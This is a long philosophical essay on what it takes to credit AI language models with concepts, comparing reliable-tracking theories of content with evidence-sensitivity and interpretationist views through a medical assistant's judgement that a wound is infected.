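# Crediting AI systems with concepts: sensitivity to evidence or reliable tracking

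## What it means to credit a machine with a concept

A concept is a reusable component of thought. Someone who thinks a wound is infected is using the concept "infected", and can use it again to think a tooth is infected or to wonder whether the cat's ear is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts and notes that categorising, inference, memory, learning and decision-making depend on them. Psychologists have long asked which concepts infants and animals have, and people now ask the same about computer programs that write fluent English. The question is awkward to answer for these programs because people rely heavily on fluent English when they credit one another with concepts.

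Suppose a user tells a text-only medical assistant that she cut her shin on a fence four days ago. She says the skin around the cut is red and hot, it hurts more than it did yesterday, and yellow fluid has started to come out. The assistant runs on a language model, a neural network that its makers trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. It replies that the wound is infected. What would have to be true of the assistant for it to have the concept "infected", rather than merely print the word after descriptions like this?

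### Words, beliefs and conceptions

Printing the word for a concept is clearly not enough to credit a machine with that concept, because a first-aid leaflet can have the same word printed on it and has no concepts.

Having a concept doesn't guarantee applying it correctly. Suppose the user has reacted badly to an antiseptic cream and there is no infection. The assistant's reply is then false, but a doctor who had only her message might well have said the same, and the doctor would need the concept of *infection* to be wrong about it. A program that answered "infected" to every message would be right about many wounds by luck, without having the concept.

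Having the concept doesn't require much knowledge either. A six-year-old who has learned only that infected cuts get worse and need a doctor can worry that her cut is infected, and the surgeon who reassures her is talking about the same thing. They share the concept's content, which is the thing or property it refers to, in this case a condition in which microbes multiply in the tissue and damage it. But the surgeon has a much larger conception of infection, where a conception is the body of beliefs and associations that a thinker connects with a concept.

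Philosophers also distinguish concepts by their cognitive significance. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance for a thinker if it is immediately obvious to her that they refer to the same thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the classic case of the Babylonian astronomers, who had two concepts of Venus without realising that both referred to the same planet. Similarly, a nurse new to a hospital might express one concept with "infected" and another with "code 7", the laboratory's label for infected samples, and not realise that they refer to the same thing until a colleague tells her.

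For the shin wound, content matters most. If the assistant's "infected" refers to infection, the assistant can have the concept even if its conception of infection is thin or lopsided. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that "pick out" can mean either that a concept refers to certain things or that a thinker sorts certain things under it. People often refer to something successfully even though they sort it badly. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles is mistaken about arthritis, and is therefore thinking about arthritis. A list of the assistant's misdiagnoses therefore does not settle what its "infected" refers to.

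### Recombining the parts of a thought

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave "reusable" in the definition a more exact form in 1982, which he called the generality constraint. Evans held that if a thinker can think that *a* is *F*, she must also have the resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which she has a conception, and to think that *b* is *F*, that *c* is *F* and so on. An assistant that can think that the shin wound is infected and that the surgical scar is healing must also be able to think that the surgical scar is infected and that the shin wound is healing. A warning light wired to one sensor on one patient fails this constraint. It may come on exactly when that patient has an infection, but no part of its signal stands for infection separately from the patient, so no part can combine with anything else.

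How demanding the Generality Constraint is depends on how it is read, as Clapp and Duhau (2011) show in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*. Evans excluded category mistakes, so nobody has to be able to think that Tuesday is infected, and he conceded that the constraint may be an ideal that thinkers only approximate. Clapp and Duhau find that anyone using the constraint has to specify what kind of ability is meant, what it is to entertain a thought, and how many of the recombined thoughts the thinker must manage. The constraint is close to trivial if all three are specified weakly, and implausible if all three are specified strongly. Requiring every recombination is enough to put in doubt whether ordinary people meet the constraint.

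Whether a language model passes the test depends almost entirely on what counts as entertaining a thought. If producing a grammatical sentence is enough, every current model passes, because it can attach "infected" to almost any noun. For Evans, entertaining a thought required knowing what it would be for the thought to be true, so an observer would have to know whether the assistant grasps what infection is before applying the test. Clapp and Duhau attribute an intermediate requirement to Elisabeth Camp: the thinker must be able to form the thought without a particular stimulus to call it up. The assistant would show something like this if a user mentioned only a sore shin and it raised the possibility of infection itself, by asking about fever. That would be evidence of a flexible component, but it would not settle what the component is about.

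Nicholas Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats "concept" as a theoretical term whose definition can be more or less demanding. A demanding definition could require everything that Shea finds in human conceptual thinking: rich and varied stores of information, working memory, goal-directed attention and monitoring of one's own thinking. A less demanding one could require only general-purpose combination, and would then credit young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals with concepts. But having concepts in that sense would not bring the powerful kinds of inference that people can make with theirs. Shea advises saying which attributes one has in mind and what they explain. He also allows that real systems may have these attributes to varying degrees. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) treats possessing a concept as itself a matter of degree,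 which it measures using information theory.

The narrow definition suits this question. A user with a cut shin needs to know whether the assistant's "infected" is about infection, and it may not matter to her whether the assistant can also imagine the smell of pus. Theorists who hold that concepts are simply sensory and motor simulations would object, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports evidence against the strong form of that view: patients who have lost the motor abilities and brain activity that go with "hammer" can still name a hammer and say what it is for.

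### What makes it true, and what shows it

In arguments about machines, it is easy to miss the difference between what makes a claim true and the evidence for it. Infection illustrates this difference. A wound is infected when microbes are damaging the tissue, and the evidence may be redness, heat, pus or a laboratory culture. These signs can appear without an infection, and a patient with a weak immune system may show few of them despite being infected.

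With concepts, too, what it means to have one is a separate question from how an observer could find out. Philosophers disagree on the first question because they disagree about what concepts are. Many take them to be mental representations, physical items inside the thinker that carry meaning. Others take them to be abilities, such as the ability to tell infected wounds from clean ones and to draw the right conclusions. A third group, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, takes them to be abstract objects, the meanings of words. Someone who favours representations will want to know what is going on inside the assistant, while someone who favours abilities may be satisfied with knowing what it can do. Even then, a few dozen answers are only a sample of what it can do.

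*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small sample of answers can show that a person understands a concept. People misunderstand concepts in few and orderly ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a correct definition from a person rules out most of the misunderstandings they might have had. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a rule that marks each candidate example or definition as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with the correct one on those questions is the correct one. Examiners look for such sets. But a keystone is only guaranteed to rule out misunderstandings found among humans, and a language model might have others.

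The seven models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, all since superseded, correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still got about 40% of the tasks wrong when they had to produce an instance of it, and about the same share when they had to edit one. When they only had to judge whether something was an instance, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

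This is good evidence against inferring that a model grasps a concept because it can define it well. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked the concepts, because Mancoridis and colleagues require *f* to match *f\** on every case, which is closer to a test for a correct conception. The man who is wrong about where arthritis occurs would fail that test too.

A more recent experiment tested a weaker requirement, that a model agree with itself. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had each of ten models produce something that met a stated condition and then judge whether its own product met it, across 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had produced a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when they had produced an invalid one. But in a set of clinical cases with mistakes that physicians had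 confirmed, the more self-consistent models also reproduced more of the mistakes. Nor can consistency show what a concept is about, because an assistant that always used "infected" for wounds that look inflamed would agree with itself perfectly.

Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that performance on a task is defeasible evidence of what cognitive scientists call competence, meaning that further information can cancel the evidence. A model may succeed because it saw the test items in training, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They recommend better-designed behavioural experiments and looking inside the model, which requires some idea of what is in there.

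### How a language model arrives at an answer

When the user sends her message, the software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms them using the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list, so the list for "hot" comes to reflect that the hot thing is the skin around a four-day-old cut. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and they differ with every message.

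After its final layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, and it holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the unfinished reply. So the assistant's general knowledge about infections is stored in its weights, while its information about this particular shin comes from the context window.

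Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given the user's message, it might go on to describe her other symptoms. Posttraining then uses examples of good replies and people's rankings of alternative replies to train the model to respond helpfully. Developers of the most advanced models add a stage that trains the model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

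A system first trained to predict words might still have concepts. For example, it might predict medical text well because something in it has come to stand for infection. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system cannot have concepts because it only predicts words. This inference ignores the system's later training and treats the goal that shaped the system as a full account of what it does.

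*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern of activity that Anthropic's researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The pattern responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. A pattern for bridges or famous landmarks in general could do the same, so the researchers checked that this one reached its strongest activity only for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz think the pattern resembles a concept in that it is sensitive, specific and causally active. They add that it must be possible to misapply a real concept, which requires some standard of correctness beyond whatever activates the pattern.

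### Two standards

We could use either of two standards to decide whether the assistant has the concept "infected". Under the *tracking standard*, a system has a concept if one of its internal states reliably correlates with the presence of what the concept refers to. This standard belongs with theories that explain what a mental state is about by what regularly causes it. Under the *evidence standard*, a system has a concept if it responds reasonably to evidence for and against the concept's application, even when that evidence is misleading. This standard draws on interpretationism, the view that a system's mental states are those that the best overall interpretation ascribes to it. Both labels are this report's shorthand rather than established terms.

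The assistant says "infected" to the user who has a bad reaction to her cream and no infection. This counts against it as a tracker, but the reply was reasonable given what she wrote. Conversely, a chemical strip that changes colour when certain bacteria are present may track infection better than any doctor does, but it cannot take account of a notice that the whole batch was faulty.

Which concept we credit the assistant with affects how we should read its reports and which errors we should expect. If it uses "infected" to mean infection, its reply gives a nurse some reason to think about antibiotics, but if it means an inflamed look, she learns only how the user described the skin. An assistant with the concept "looks inflamed" will miss an infected wound when medication keeps the redness down, and will keep saying "infected" after a reliable culture has come back clean. One with the concept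 "infected" should go wrong mainly where the evidence would also have misled a careful doctor.

Some mental states also require the concept. An assistant without the concept of infection can't believe, doubt or conceal that a wound is infected. If the assistant tells a second user that her wound is fine and it turns out to be infected, an investigator can't conclude that the assistant lied without first establishing that it was capable of thinking the wound was infected.

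## Reliable tracking as the standard, and its problems

The tracking standard gives anyone investigating the medical assistant something definite to look for, an internal state that is active when a user's wound is infected and inactive when it isn't. They can look for this state without first deciding whether the assistant understands anything.

The standard also fits a scientific picture of the mind. A percent sign means percent only because people agreed to use it that way, but thoughts can't all get their content by agreement, since people need thoughts before they can agree on anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes an alternative, on which thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause the mental representations in them. Tree rings represent a tree's age in a similar sense, without anyone's agreement. If such connections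 can give thoughts their content, a purely physical system can think about things.

Causes also tie a representation to particular things, which resemblance can't do. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

Researchers can measure the connection. The *hit rate* is the share of infected wounds for which the state comes on, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of uninfected wounds for which it does. Suppose a clinic gives the assistant messages about 500 infected wounds and 500 uninfected ones, and the state comes on for 450 of the infected wounds and 25 of the others. Its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Both figures matter because a state that was always on would have a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

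### What the theories add to correlation

Nearly everything correlates with something, so a theory of this kind has to pick out the correlations that give a state its content. Fred Dretske's 1981 theory used the idea of information. He defined information so that a state carries the information that a wound is infected only if the probability of infection is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. The assistant's state doesn't meet this standard, because the wound was infected in only 450 of the 475 cases in which the state came on, or about 95%. Later theorists required less, as Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Some require only that the state raise the probability of infection.

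Dretske's strict definition rules out error, because a state that carries the information that a wound is infected can't occur when the wound is clean. But people do have false thoughts, so he tied content to the information a state carries at the end of a learning period, which makes mistakes possible afterwards. In his later theory, which the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises, an internal state at first only indicates some condition. Conditioning then links the state to a movement because it indicates that condition, and indicating it becomes the state's function.

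Jerry Fodor worked with causes instead. Under what he called the "crude causal theory", a mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it. *Covariance II*, a chapter on his work, points out that this theory also faces false alarms and misses, since some non-cats cause the "cat" symbol and some cats fail to. Fodor also required a representation to affect what the system does in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. A state of the assistant that correlated perfectly with infection but did not affect its replies would not count as a representation.

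Teleosemantic theories, such as Ruth Millikan's and Karen Neander's, add biological function. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals to survive, so pumping is its function. It keeps that function even when disease stops it from pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this makes room for error, because a state can likewise have the function of indicating something and fail to do it. For example, toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Toads with that state caught more flies, so Neander holds that it represents small, dark, moving things. Nicholas Shea and others allow functions to come from learning too, if feedback kept a state in place because of the information it carried.

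### Language models as trackers

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet each of these conditions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Small classifiers could still identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%, so the activations carried information about the board. When the researchers edited those activations, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, so the information affected its predictions. The model can't have relied on memory of past games, because it did equally well on a quarter of the possible games that the researchers had left out of training.

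In discussing the requirement that a state's effects resemble ordinary reasoning, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Musker and Pavlick on words such as "mop". When people decide whether an object is a mop, they rely more on its structure and how someone uses it than on its maker's purpose. GPT-4's answers showed the same pattern, although Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that it had a causal model of mops.

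Training selects weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution selects traits that help animals reproduce. Evolution works on random mutations, while training moves the weights directly towards lower error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes give a standard for whether something is working properly.

The case that these models represent something is good, though the evidence is less tidy than the 1.7% figure suggests. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Othello-GPT may choose its moves using thousands of separate rules instead of a few general ones. They also accept that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of their conditions to some degree. Othello is also an unusually easy case because a list of moves determines the position of every piece, whereas a message about a sore shin leaves open whether the wound is infected.

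### Does training history fix content?

If selection gives a state its content, an AI system's concepts depend on how it was trained. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that they depend instead on what people use the system for. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded it only for predicting text. The function of an internal state is then whatever it does to help the chatbot answer them.

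Engineers usually don't know what a given state does, so it seems hard for their intentions to give it a function. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the minerals had the function of forming plates. There is also a second point in the abstract, that people who study a model's internals mostly want to know how it does its present job, and what it did during training may be a poor guide to that.

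Each view has an odd consequence. If history fixes content, two physically identical systems can differ in what they think about. A file of weights produced by chance would have no concepts, even if it were identical to the assistant's. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says such theories are controversial because of this dependence on the past. If use fixes content, a novelist who buys the assistant to write hospital dialogue might change what its states are about without changing any weights. Its content would also come from other people's purposes, as the percent sign's does, and the tracking standard was supposed to avoid that.

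Both views also make it harder to measure whether the assistant meets the standard, because no test of its present states would reveal its history or its owner's plans.

### A horse, or a cow at night

A man who sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse has made a mistake. But if his "horse" state is about whatever triggers it, then it is about horses and cows at night, and he was right. This is the *disjunction problem*. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue, applies it to neural networks. If a pattern activates for horses and for some cows in the dark, researchers who rely on correlation alone can't tell whether the network is representing horses and sometimes getting them wrong, or correctly representing a category that includes both horses and those cows.

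The assistant has the same problem. Suppose all 25 of its false alarms were bad reactions to antiseptic cream. Its false-alarm rate is 5% if its state means "infected", but zero if the state means "infected or reacting to a cream". We have to decide what the state is supposed to detect before we can calculate either rate, so we can't use the rates to determine what the state is about.

The obvious reply is that only causes operating under *normal conditions* count. In daylight the man wouldn't mistake a cow for a horse, so the state isn't about cows. This deals well with fog, darkness and hallucinogenic drugs. But even in perfect light, a horse causes a pattern on the retina, which in turn causes the "horse" state, and restricting causes to normal conditions doesn't settle whether the state is about the horse or the pattern. It is also hard to define normal conditions without assuming what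 the state is about. If the clinic calls conditions normal when patients have no reactions to creams, it has already decided that the state is supposed to detect infection.

Robert Rupert's reply, the Best Test Theory (1999), uses something close to a hit rate. A mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. Suppose a symbol occurs in four of a thinker's six encounters with foxes, all three of her encounters with dogs and one of her four encounters with wolves. It refers to dogs because they cause it at the highest rate, even though foxes have caused it more often. The theory excludes "dog, or fox at night" because that isn't a natural kind. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes oink, oink?" than on meeting a pig. On Rupert's theory, her "pig" would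 then refer to the question.

Fodor replied with a theory he called *asymmetric dependence*. He proposed that a state means horse if it is a law that horses cause it, and every other cause depends on that law while the law does not depend on them. Cows at night, for example, cause the "horse" state only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too, but if better street lighting stopped cows from causing it, horses still would. The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise, when a dog salivates at a bell because the bell used to come with food, its saliva would mean food.

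This deals with the cow, but some causes of the state don't depend on horses. An electrode could produce the state directly, and researchers can switch on a state in a language model by editing its activations. It is also unclear why cows should cause the state only because horses do, unless the state already means horse.

Fodor's test can even assign the wrong concept. Suppose only descriptions of inflammation trigger the assistant's "infected" state. A drug that kept infected wounds from looking inflamed would break the link between infection and the state, but descriptions of inflamed skin would still trigger it. The link with infection depends on the link with inflammation, not the other way round, so by Fodor's test the state means "looks inflamed". If the assistant also responds to fevers, swabs and laboratory results, no single link supports all the others, so the state has no content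 on Fodor's theory.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober treat the choice between a thing and its signs as a separate problem from the cow at night. They call solving both at once "the hard problem" for theories built only from causes and probabilities. According to a summary on PhilArchive, Peter Schulte uses perceptual constancies to extend Neander's theory to deal with signs. A ball looks the same colour at noon and at dusk, although the light reaching the eye is different, which is some reason to think that vision represents the ball and not the light. Similarly, if an assistant's state stayed the same across a description of pus, a positive swab and a surgeon's letter, that would be some reason to think that the state represents the infection and not its signs.

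*Selected function* best handles the case of the cow at night. If a state was selected for detecting horses, it is about horses, and it malfunctions when a cow triggers it. But selection may not determine a single content. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when dogs appear and make the rabbits freeze. Those rabbits survive more often, so the neurons' function seems to be detecting dogs. Fodor objected that selection would have favoured the neurons equally for detecting things that look like dogs. Millikan and Neander replied that dogs eat rabbits and things that merely look like dogs don't. Nicholas Agar then suggested that the neurons detect predators of a certain kind, since being eaten is what matters to a rabbit. PhilPapers lists this indeterminacy as the main objection to teleological theories.

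The indeterminacy is worse for a language model. Because the model predicts text, infection affects it only through what people write about infection, so Millikan's and Neander's theories have no counterpart here to the dog eating the rabbit.

Philosophers disagree about how much this work achieved. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, who said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought the theories had made important progress.

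One commenter on the dialogue about the horse proposed looking at what the observer predicts next. If he expects a torch to show a horse and it shows a cow, he was wrong. If he thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, he may have meant exactly "horse, or cow at night". On this proposal, the content of the observer's state depends on what he does with it as well as on what causes it.

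### When only the surroundings change

Suppose the clinic's assistant goes on sale to the public, where only one in a hundred of the wounds people ask about is infected. Its hit rate is still 90% and its false-alarm rate is still 5%. Out of 1,000 wounds, it detects nine of the ten infected ones and raises about 50 false alarms, so the chance that a wound is infected when the state comes on is about 15%, compared with 95% in the clinic. If having the concept required the state to make infection probable, the assistant would have lost the concept when it went on sale.

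The false-alarm rate can change too. It might climb from 5% to 30% if a new antiseptic cream gives many people red, weeping skin. A doctor who moved to a town where everyone used the cream would make more mistakes at first, but she would still have the concept of infection.

Tying content to normal conditions or to past selection largely solves this problem. The doctor's state has its function because of what it did before she moved. Some philosophers hold that a trait loses a function when recent selection no longer maintains it, which is why penguins' flippers are no longer for flying. This is less of a problem for a language model whose weights stay fixed after training.

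Changing the surroundings doesn't help when two things have always gone together. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart and thought were one. Anything that stopped jadeite from causing the thought "jade" would have stopped nephrite as well, so neither link depended one-sidedly on the other, and asymmetric dependence doesn't settle what the thought was about.

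### Concepts that never score a hit

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning with *phlogiston*, a substance they thought burning things gave off. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so a "phlogiston" state has no hit rate, and every activation of it is a false alarm. But the chemists clearly had the concept, and some of them had good reasons for applying it.

Causal theorists can say that their conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary, and that concepts with no instances, such as "phlogiston", get their content in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this ad hoc. A better reply is that "phlogiston" is built from concepts that do have instances, such as "substance", "burning" and "release". This works if the chemists who used the concept agreed on its definition, but two chemists who disagreed about much of the definition could still argue about the same supposed substance.

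Fodor's theory can also appeal to a law connecting phlogiston with the symbol "phlogiston" that would hold even if phlogiston didn't exist. This appeal fails for Vulcan, a planet astronomers once believed in, because laws connect properties, not individuals. It also makes tracking impossible to measure, since nobody can check how a thinker responds to a substance that doesn't exist.

### Thinkers who are often wrong

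A doctor whose laboratory keeps sending her false results may be wrong about infection for years. She could identify it less reliably than a nurse who goes by the smell of the dressing, but she still has the concept of infection. Accounts based on selected function handle her case well, because a state can have a function that it seldom performs. Godfrey-Smith counts unreliable representation among the things that teleosemantics explains better than its rivals.

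The reliable-tracking standard has more trouble with a representation that has been wrong from the start. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, defends her earlier argument that tracking theories can't allow for certain representations that always go wrong in the same way. One of her examples is "intrinsically heavy". Nothing is heavy independently of gravity, but the same objects on Earth might always seem intrinsically heavy to someone. That mistake would explain why the person expected a boulder to be just as hard to lift on the moon. Marc Artiga, who defends teleosemantics, agrees that the theory can't account for clean cases like this but denies that this is a problem.

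### Success by proxy

The opposite problem is that a network can score well without having the concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions the possibility that a network learns to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If wolves nearly always appear in snow and huskies rarely do, the network will score well, but it will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

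In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) proposes the term *functional concept proxy* for what such networks have. On his fairly modest account, a concept is a representation that is stable, can be revised after new experiences and combines with other representations. A functional concept proxy is a part of a network that gives it abilities similar to or better than those concepts give people, but fails in some circumstances in a way that shows it is only a proxy. In the "Clever Hans problem", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language, a network relies on a feature that stops working on new data. In Boge's "Actually Smart Hans problem", the feature keeps working, but no human has a concept of it.

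Failure in some circumstances can't be enough to make something a proxy, because people with concepts fail too. The way it fails has to matter, and adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, make this hard to judge. In a famous example, a change too small for people to notice made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) also describes real stop signs that a classifier labeled as yield signs because researchers had put a few stickers on them.

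Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, question whether reliability alone justifies the common judgment that the classifier was wrong about the sign. They imagine a network that programmers train on two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without. The network learns to respond to a complicated structural property, *S*, that most of the photographs in the first pile have and most in the second lack. Nothing in the training ensures that *S* goes with stop signs anywhere else. If stickers leave a stop sign without *S*, the network does not respond to it. But if the network is a detector of *S* rather than of stop signs, it is still working perfectly and has not misclassified the sign.

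Cappelen and Dever argue that people who want to stop talking about content and simply treat the detector's output as reliable evidence still have to say what it is reliable evidence of. They don't conclude from this that the output means *S*. They think external factors, such as a system's causal history, determine its content.

*S* needn't be a quirk of one set of photographs. Buckner reports 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new images well. When the researchers removed the features that people can't perceive, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate, so these features do help to predict what is in a picture. Buckner compares them to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green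 and grue, and every stop sign in the training set may likewise be an instance of *S*.

Counting only normal conditions would exclude the stickers, but a detector of *S* and a detector of stop signs agree when there are no stickers, so this restriction doesn't show which one the programmers built. Asymmetric dependence favours *S*, because stop signs trigger the detector by way of *S*. Selected function favours stop signs if the labels on the photographs count as what training selected for. But responding to *S* reduced the error as much as responding to stop signs would have, just as responding to things that look like dogs would have protected the rabbits.

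If we judge the detector by what people use it for, it makes an error when it misses a stop sign, because cars need to stop at stop signs. Missing the sign would also be an error if the detector had been responding to the posts that hold the signs up. Judging it this way therefore shows what the detector is for but leaves open whether it has the concept "stop sign".

In another experiment that Buckner describes, Zhou and Firestone in 2019 showed people nonsense images that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the networks' labels. People did much better than chance on most of the images. Their proposed explanation is that the networks detect resemblances much as people do but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A driver who finds stickers on a sign can remember seeing a stop sign at this junction yesterday, or suspect tampering, and so decide that it is a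 stop sign, however odd it looks.

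## Sensitivity to evidence as the standard

The driver decides that a stickered sign is still a stop sign by weighing how it looks against what else she knows. On the evidence standard, we look for this kind of weighing when we ask whether a system has a concept. The standard grew out of the question of how someone who knew nothing about another person's language or thoughts could work out what that person meant.

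### Radical interpretation

Donald Davidson called this task *radical interpretation*. His interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker accepts, and in what circumstances, but doesn't know what any of them mean. If the speaker accepts "Es regnet" mostly when it is raining nearby, the interpreter can guess that the sentence means that it is raining. The guess relies on the speaker usually being right about the weather. If she might be wrong about everything, "Es regnet" could mean anything. Davidson therefore adopted a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true.

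Charity about truth has strange results if we push it far enough. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, reports Davidson's speculation that nobody ever believed the earth was flat, because anyone so wrong about the earth could not have been thinking about it. Charity about truth also favours reading the medical assistant's "infected" as "infected or reacting to a cream", because that reading makes the assistant's reply about the cream reaction true.

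David Lewis proposed in 1974 that charity should concern what a person ought to believe. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains the proposal through Lewis's example of Karl, an ordinary man whose beliefs and desires we have to work out from the physical facts alone. Lewis used two principles. Under Rationalisation, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, for example, they should make raising it a good idea. Under Charity, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis suggested making "ought to believe" more exact by requiring a common method of learning that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Karl can then be wrong about a great deal if he has had bad evidence.

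### Why consistency leaves content open

In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Robert Williams develops Lewis's idea into a theory of what gives thoughts their content. He holds that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that best accounts for how she is disposed to act, given what she has experienced. Which interpretation is correct therefore depends on what "best accounts for" means.

It might mean only that her beliefs and desires fit together. Lewis had a simple model of this, in which an interpretation consists of a probability function *P* for the agent's beliefs and a utility function *U* for her basic values. Suppose she has received evidence *e* and is considering an action *b*. The value of *b* to her is

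$$V(b) = \sum_w P(w \mid e, b)\,U(w)$$

where *w* ranges over all the ways the world might be. An interpretation fits her if, whatever evidence she receives, she then does whatever has the highest value. This is *structural rationality*, which concerns the pattern of someone's attitudes and ignores what they are about.

Far too many interpretations fit a person's behavior. Siantonas illustrates this problem, which Williams calls the bubble puzzle, with a woman named Lucy. She is in Leeds and has just signed the papers for a house in York. She lives before telephones, so she can't perceive or affect anything in York from Leeds. On the ordinary interpretation, she believes that the house is standing there now and wants to own it. On a paranoid one, she believes that nothing exists outside the small region she can currently perceive and affect, and she doesn't care. She signed, on this interpretation,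 because she expected signing to lead to her sleeping in a pleasant bedroom on Tuesday. Her paranoid beliefs are consistent and would lead her to do exactly what she does.

Single words can also be reinterpreted without changing when sentences are true. Suppose each patient at a clinic has one injured shin and one locker key. We could take "Ana's shin" to refer to Ana's key, and "infected" to refer to the property a key has when its owner's shin is infected. "Ana's shin is infected" would then be true in exactly the same circumstances as before. If we reinterpret the rest of her doctor's vocabulary to match, the doctor's beliefs will be just as consistent and just as often true. This is the *permutation argument*, and it means that consistency alone cannot show that the doctor is thinking about shins.

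Williams therefore adds *substantive rationality*, which does depend on what the attitudes are about. Wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake is unreasonable no matter how well it fits with the person's other desires, and so is concluding from an ordinary day that the world will explode tomorrow. For Williams, being substantively rational means responding to good reasons as one should. Someone who has examined 500 emeralds and found them all green has good reason to think that all emeralds are green. On a plausible view of evidence, she has no such reason to think they are all grue, Goodman's invented colour, even though every emerald she has seen is also grue. If she generalises from her sample, she comes out as more reasonable if we interpret her concept as meaning "green" rather than "grue".

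The same point applies to the locker keys. Infection explains why a patient has a fever, but being the key of an infected patient doesn't explain anything. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) argues that a twisted interpretation makes a thinker less reasonable because it makes her hypotheses about properties that are unfit to explain what she observes.

Lucy's case requires more. It must be unreasonable for her either to think that York has vanished or to suspend judgement about York, because otherwise an interpretation on which she has no opinion would do as well as the ordinary one. Some philosophers, such as subjective Bayesians, won't grant this much. They put few limits on what a reasonable person may believe before seeing any evidence, and they deny that someone who generalises about grue is any less reasonable. On Williams's theory, their disagreement with him about evidence is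 also a disagreement about what people are thinking.

### How "wrong" gets its reference

"Wrong" is a hard case for tracking. Williams describes two imaginary communities, adapted from a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. The citizens of Utilitas blame people who fail to produce as much pleasure as they could, while those of Kantopia blame people who act on principles they couldn't will everyone to follow. A Kantopian says it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save many, and a citizen of Utilitas says it isn't. Many philosophers think the two are disagreeing, which would mean they are talking about the same property. But different properties prompt the word in each community, so if it referred to whatever prompted it, the two wouldn't be disagreeing.

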